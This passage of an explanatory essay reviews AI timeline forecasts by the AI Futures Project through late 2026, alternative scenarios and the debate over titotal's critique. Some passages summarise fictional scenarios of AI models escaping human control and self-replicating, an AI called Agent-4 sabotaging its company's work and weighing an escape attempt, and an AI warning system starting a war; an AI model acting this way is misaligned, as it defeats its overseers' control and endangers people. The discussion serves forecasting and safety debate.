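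New measurements at the time did not show clearly which way the forecast should move. GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, had a time horizon of 26 minutes. The AI Futures Project calculated that this implied a doubling time of about seven months counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, or about four months counting from April 1, the date it gave for the publication of its own model. The second figure seems to contain an error, because it allows 3.2 months between April 1 and August 7. The actual interval is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of a little over five months.

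The new model also forecasts a different milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition doesn't require the AI to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer, so dates for it are not directly comparable with those for the superhuman coder. The authors' medians for the Automated Coder moved earlier twice in 2026:

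| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2, 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 16, 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) attributes the April change mostly to new evidence. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements that showed a faster trend, and the latest models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

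Kokotajlo also made a judgment call, lowering the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new doubling rate, so the old uncertainty about the required horizon was still affecting the forecast.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. With more data, they raised the main figure to about 75% in July, and by August the project put the pace at 70% to 90%.

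The August forecasts, which assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, changed less than the method used to make them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder needs and people disagreed strongly about whether growth was superexponential. titotal had raised the second point a year earlier. The authors added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and another, which they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

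In its simplest form, the preferred method extrapolates the speed-up minus 1, the same quantity that the 2025 code had got wrong. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. The target speed-up is less uncertain than a target time horizon, but the current speed-up is hard to measure. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR believed was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of four times in April 2026.

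All three methods gave similar dates, and the authors found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate teams would be, because the same forecasters chose the inputs to all three methods.

### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, the forecasts moved sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to derive a speed-up from AI of 1.7 times. That put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

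Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. On November 10, all of the update's authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder and is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

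METR's report was the largest single reason for the change, and Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn it and other evidence into dates for the superhuman AI researcher. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. Extending the speed-ups reported by staff at AI companies gave mid-2028. The runs of their existing model that matched the 1.7 figure had a median of February 2027. Requiring those runs to also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May moved the date later.

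The February date deserves less trust than the straight-line results because it comes from a small set of runs that were unlikely under the model. The authors tried to work out why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the post might contain modeling errors.

The METR report also changed minds outside the project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected other people's revised forecasts, including that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030. But the blogger Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, came to think that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that the report is evidence about automating AI research but not about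 what happens afterwards. People with long timelines often expect AI that is superb at AI research to be held up elsewhere, for example by the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, and they could still be right despite the report.

This objection is strong against the 35% to 65% figure for AI that surpasses top experts at nearly everything, but it doesn't affect the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Tadepalli also objected that Anthropic may have sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments. This does affect the 2027 forecast, because AI's own contribution would then be smaller than the 1.7 times the update relied on.

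## What alternative scenarios were written, and how were the critiques received?

Several people wrote alternatives to AI 2027, but there seems to be no public record of anyone receiving the $2,500 that the AI Futures Project offered for a good one. titotal's critique of the timelines model drew a much larger response. Much of the argument was about titotal's tone and whether anyone should act on such a model.

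### A depression, a war and a chip shortage

The first alternative appeared on April 6, 2025, three days after the launch. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) keeps most of AI 2027's technical assumptions but changes the politics. A trade war grows into a "Second Great Depression" that ruins many AI companies. In late 2026 China invades Taiwan, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their own factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. Replacing it will take more than four years. By the end of 2027 AI progress has almost stopped, and activists have a chance to win a treaty limiting new chip factories. Yitz called the title somewhat tongue-in-cheek, since much of the scenario is horrific.

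The AI Futures Project replied that this could happen, and gave the example of three independent shocks with a 30% chance each. At least one would happen 66% of the time, but all three, as in Yitz's story, would happen less than 3% of the time. The shocks in the story are connected, though. The depression disrupts plans for new chip factories, and American politicians care less about Taiwan once they import few of its chips. Connections like these raise the chance of all three shocks above 3% and lower the chance of at least one below 66%.

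The technology writer Azeem Azhar had estimated that American tariffs could make a leading data center 15% to 17% more expensive. The AI Futures Project answered that tariffs would probably delay AI by a few months at most, because the computing power used to train the largest AI was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, computing power grows 17% in about six weeks. The project accepted that a full recession, which Yitz had imagined, might matter more.

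Yitz's story also depends on the assumption that thousands of copies of the same AI think so much alike that together they are worth only about ten extremely fast colleagues. So in early 2027, research goes only three times as fast even though the leading Chinese company has an AI somewhat better than its best human researcher. A commenter on LessWrong found this assumption very questionable and thought much of the disagreement came from it.

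The writer Steve Newman had raised a more general version of the problem. AI 2027's takeoff forecast fits about a hundred years of ordinary research into roughly one, and he argued that a single step AI cannot speed up would prevent that. The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who suggested that if the 1,000 best mathematicians were each copied a billion times and ran 1,000 times faster, mathematics would advance more than 1,000 times faster. That may be true, but his example starts with 1,000 different minds, while Yitz's company has copies of one. Greenblatt also said that a shortage of computing power for experiments could be a very important limit, and computing power is what runs out in Yitz's story.

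About a month after the launch, Kokotajlo told Yitz that very few people had taken up the offer and that this scenario was the front-runner for overall quality. However, it didn't meet the bar, mainly because it ended too soon. He wanted to know when AGI would arrive, what happened in 2028 and 2029, and how things would turn out for humanity. The published terms hadn't required a story to go that far. The request was still reasonable, because a chip shortage that only delays the events of AI 2027 by several years leaves most of its argument intact.

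### Incompetent AIs and rogue AIs

titotal's *Slopworld 2035* (2025) rejects the idea that a very good AI coder could bootstrap its way to superintelligence. In this story, AI destroys civilization while remaining less capable than human experts.

The scenario begins with Vastum, a company that buys an architecture firm and replaces 99% of the architects with a chatbot. The chatbot only fills in a form for an older design program, and underpaid workers in India secretly take over when customers get frustrated. The design for one apartment building leaves out the boiler room and puts the basement in the wrong place, and the residents get permanent black mold. But the design was so cheap that the developer still makes a bigger profit than usual. Other industries do the same, and companies dismiss the experts who object as people protecting their jobs. Finally, an AI warning system mistakes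 escaped balloons for nuclear missiles and starts a war.

titotal wrote that the story "probably won't happen", because the public already distrusts technology companies and would demand regulation long before things got so bad. Yet titotal considered it likelier than the usual stories of AI doom. It needs much less capable AI, and it could happen even if the AIs were perfectly well-meaning. Better AI would not remove the danger either, as long as people's trust in it grew faster than its abilities.

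*Slopworld 2035* also warns about AI 2027's story format. Readers suspend disbelief for fiction when they should do the opposite for a forecast, and a story has to state that one thing happened even when its author is unsure. In its December 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project praised *Slopworld* and recommended it as a guide to the future titotal expects, while noting that titotal doesn't stand behind it as a forecast. The recommendation still overstates titotal's view a little, since titotal expected only some of the story's elements to come true.

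Alvin Ånestrand, who had reviewed a draft of AI 2027, thought the real future would be more chaotic. Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* branches off in mid-2026, when AIs begin to copy themselves and operate without human control. Their number reaches about 100,000 by November 2026 and a million by the following spring. Most earn money, often for the people who released them, and only about 3% have destructive goals. The damage still leads to mass protests, a movement for AI rights and new regulation in many countries.

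AI 2027 puts the United States in the lead. In Ånestrand's version, constant crises push governments to cooperate, and the world ends up divided into two "half-worlds" of equal power. They expand into the solar system together under a treaty.

Despite the protests in Ånestrand's story, only 8% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem by April 2027, compared with 5% in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project had defended its low numbers by arguing that the most frightening abilities would stay secret and that this poll rarely moves much. For example, only 1% had named climate change a month earlier. The secrecy argument can't apply when a million rogue AIs are at large, so Ånestrand's 8% looks too low.

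A public reply from the AI 2027 authors is hard to find. One LessWrong writer complained that Kokotajlo had engaged with several weaker critiques while this scenario had "yet to be noticed."

### Who won the $2,500?

There is no record of payment for any of these scenarios. Kokotajlo turned down Yitz's as it stood but invited a longer version. The December reply describes *Slopworld* as a response to the project's contest but mentions no prize for it. titotal's $500 was for the critique of the timelines model. There is no record that Ånestrand's scenario was entered. The project doesn't appear to have published a list of winners, so it may have paid someone without announcing it.

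The AI Futures Project also got some alternative scenarios outside the bounties. David Abecassis, who had given early feedback on AI 2027, wrote a different branch of the story, and the project linked to it from its site. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a scenario of about 6,000 words that begins with a four-way race in early 2027, came out of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Its author worked with the AI Futures Project team, and Lifland and Kokotajlo helped shape it. Such help probably suits long scenarios better than a prize does, because a writer who relies on the prize has to finish the scenario before learning whether it qualifies.

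Other readers objected to particular events in AI 2027. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, asked why Agent-4, the AI that the company catches sabotaging its work, doesn't fight back when the company cuts off its shared memory, since it should have expected this. Kokotajlo called this a good objection, according to the AI Futures Project. He answered that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at company politics, that the committee might decide out of its sight, and that an early escape attempt would be very risky. He also said that if Agent-4 could persuade the company not to act, the scenario would lead to the "race" ending, so readers could treat the objection as a reason to doubt the "slowdown" ending.

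A member of the AI 2027 team later wrote on LessWrong that they wished more of the good criticism had been about the scenario. They were surprised that critics focused on the timelines model, which had received perhaps 5% as much effort. Another commenter thought this was natural, since the early date was the most striking claim and the timelines model was easier to fault because less work had gone into it.

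### Should anyone act on a weak model?

titotal was most opposed to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them", and reported having seen this happen with AI 2027. Physicists generally want a model to have either a strong conceptual justification or a good match with existing data before they rely on it, and titotal thought this one had neither. titotal declined to offer an alternative, saying that precise yearly forecasts would only encourage overconfidence. People should instead make plans that can survive extreme uncertainty about AI and avoid actions that could "blow up in your face."

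The AI Futures Project replied that it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely. It said the alternative to modeling was "vibes", meaning unaided intuition, and it thought intuition worked better with a model than without one. It compared AI 2027 to a war game about an invasion of Taiwan, which can help an army prepare even though no one expects a real war to follow the script.

Lifland's example was someone deciding whether to go to law school. The costs come first and the benefits are spread over a career, so the choice depends partly on when AGI arrives. Someone who ignores the question is in effect assuming that AGI is far away, while someone who considers it might see a 10% chance of AGI before graduation and still enroll. "Extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle the matter, because it can mean very different probabilities. For example, if AGI were equally likely to arrive in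 each of the next 1,000 years, the chance of its arriving during a three-year degree would be 0.3%.

Lifland is right that people can't avoid making some estimate, but titotal doubted that this particular model improved on a rough guess, and Lifland's point doesn't show that it did. Corrections and improvements moved the model's median by more than two years, so nobody should have planned around the original date. Still, critics could find the mistakes only because the authors had published their assumptions and code, which made the forecast much easier to correct than a hunch about 2027 would have been.

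On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, one commenter asked which less shoddy model titotal would have people use. Another replied that titotal had advised planning for a wide range of outcomes. This second commenter said that someone who wanted models could use many, including some in which progress slows or stops, and give AI 2027's model very little weight.

A third commenter denied that a bad model is always better than none. Their examples were the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and the economics paper *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which helped politicians justify austerity in Europe before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. Both are good examples because the models' apparent rigor made bad conclusions more persuasive. The first commenter then explained that intuition deserved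 no special status and that by "model" they had meant any basis for a decision, including intuition, which left little to disagree about.

A longer reply on the same forum called the critique "phenomenal" and accepted its technical points, but argued that flawed forecasts can still be useful. It questioned why the warning was directed at the few people who might be doing too much about AI when most do nothing, and argued that doing nothing is also a bet. Saving less for a few years or delaying having children seemed like a fair hedge to the writer, who had found no examples that would do irreversible damage if AGI came late. Delaying children is a poor example, however, because some people who wait will find that they can't have them.

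The writer's argument about careers in AI policy is stronger. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state politics or work with the current administration, whereas someone who expects it in 30 years might first build expertise. A compromise between these plans could work badly in both cases, so even rough evidence about when AGI will arrive is valuable. The writer admitted that false alarms might do more harm than missed ones in this field, by damaging its advocates' credibility. Another commenter worried about a greater harm, that people would use forecasts of early AGI to justify policies that worsened relations between the United States and China and made war more likely.

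### The word "bad"

Titotal's critique received more votes on LessWrong and the EA Forum than Mowshowitz had ever had for a post, as he noted in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025). He praised titotal for sharing code, doing the math and letting the authors respond before publication. He agreed that the model should have included more uncertainty, but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. He thought the objections changed how soon superhuman coders were likely to arrive, but didn't refute the basic argument. He still found 2027 plausible, although his own median was substantially later.

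Mowshowitz stressed that uncertainty also meant AI might arrive sooner than the authors expected. A reader pointed out that by mid-2025 it could not arrive much sooner, because 2027 was at most two years away.

Mowshowitz objected to titotal's title, which calls the timeline models "bad", and to similar jabs throughout the post. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, had defended the title, arguing that many people read nothing else and that titotal wanted to tell them the model did not deserve its prestige. Mowshowitz answered that the title was well chosen if the aim was to lower the model's status, but that he hoped for a better aim.

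A LessWrong commenter called this an unfair double standard, arguing that AI 2027 had used gripping fiction and a publicity campaign to raise the status of short timelines, methods that work whether or not the claims are true. Someone who had helped make AI 2027 replied that it had done nothing as crude as calling an opponent's work "bad" in a title, and that it had gone through dozens of drafts and an unusually intense review. Another defender of Mowshowitz would have preferred a specific accusation in the title, such as that the graphs were made up, though the critique covered much more than graphs. The first commenter looked through older titles on LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, found that most were fairly neutral, and partly changed their mind, but still worried that a rule against harsh titles would discourage criticism from outsiders.

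The word "bad" in the title was an honest summary of titotal's view and didn't mislead anyone about the contents, though a title that gave a reason would have been more informative. Mowshowitz's complaint is fair as style advice, but it has no bearing on whether the critique was right.

The economist Tyler Cowen took the public critique of AI 2027 as proof that warnings about AI needed formal modeling and traditional peer review. Mowshowitz called this absurd, arguing that a detailed public critique followed by corrections was peer review. His readers objected that journals review work before publication, while most people who saw AI 2027 would never see the critique.

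The team's own account supports those readers. Hundreds of people had reviewed the scenario, and the later reviewers also received the timelines forecast, but almost none seem to have looked at it. The team asked the FutureSearch forecasters mainly for estimates to put into the model, and nobody raised the problems that titotal later found. A journal would have sent the model to people whose job was to examine it, though they might not have caught the coding error.

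### A commissioned critique of AI 2040

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published another scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and humanity hands control to AIs in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the scenario's plan as "a wish list" rather than another prediction.

Before the launch, the project paid a consultant to work part-time for a year, mostly finding faults in drafts. The authors fixed some of the faults, then asked the consultant to publish the remaining objections alongside the launch. They did not review the text first. The consultant disclosed the payment and warned readers not to treat the piece as fully unbiased.

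One objection was that *AI 2040* is an "optimistic forecast", so readers can't tell what the authors want from what they merely consider realistic. In the story, experts declare alignment a science in 2038 and people hand over power just two years later, which could be either the best outcome the authors can imagine or the best they think politics will allow. The consultant wanted a far slower handover and had advised removing every date after the agreement. With 2040 in the title, many people would hear only that the authors recommend giving AIs power by then. AI 2027's title had caused a similar problem.

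The consultant also thought the authors took a race between the United States and China too much for granted. Each government might become more afraid of what AI would do to its power at home, and describing a race as the default could help bring one about.

The last objection was that the authors accepted a sudden takeoff too uncritically, given that AIs had improved enormously on tests but, apart from AI companies' revenue, their effects on the world had been underwhelming. Kokotajlo replied that he sympathized with the other criticisms but not this one. He said he had made more public predictions about AI's effects than almost anyone, and that revenue had grown faster than AI 2027 predicted. He also argued that AI speeding up research inside AI companies was a real-world effect, and probably the most important kind. METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic later strengthened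 that point, though it is weak evidence of how quickly the rest of the economy will change.
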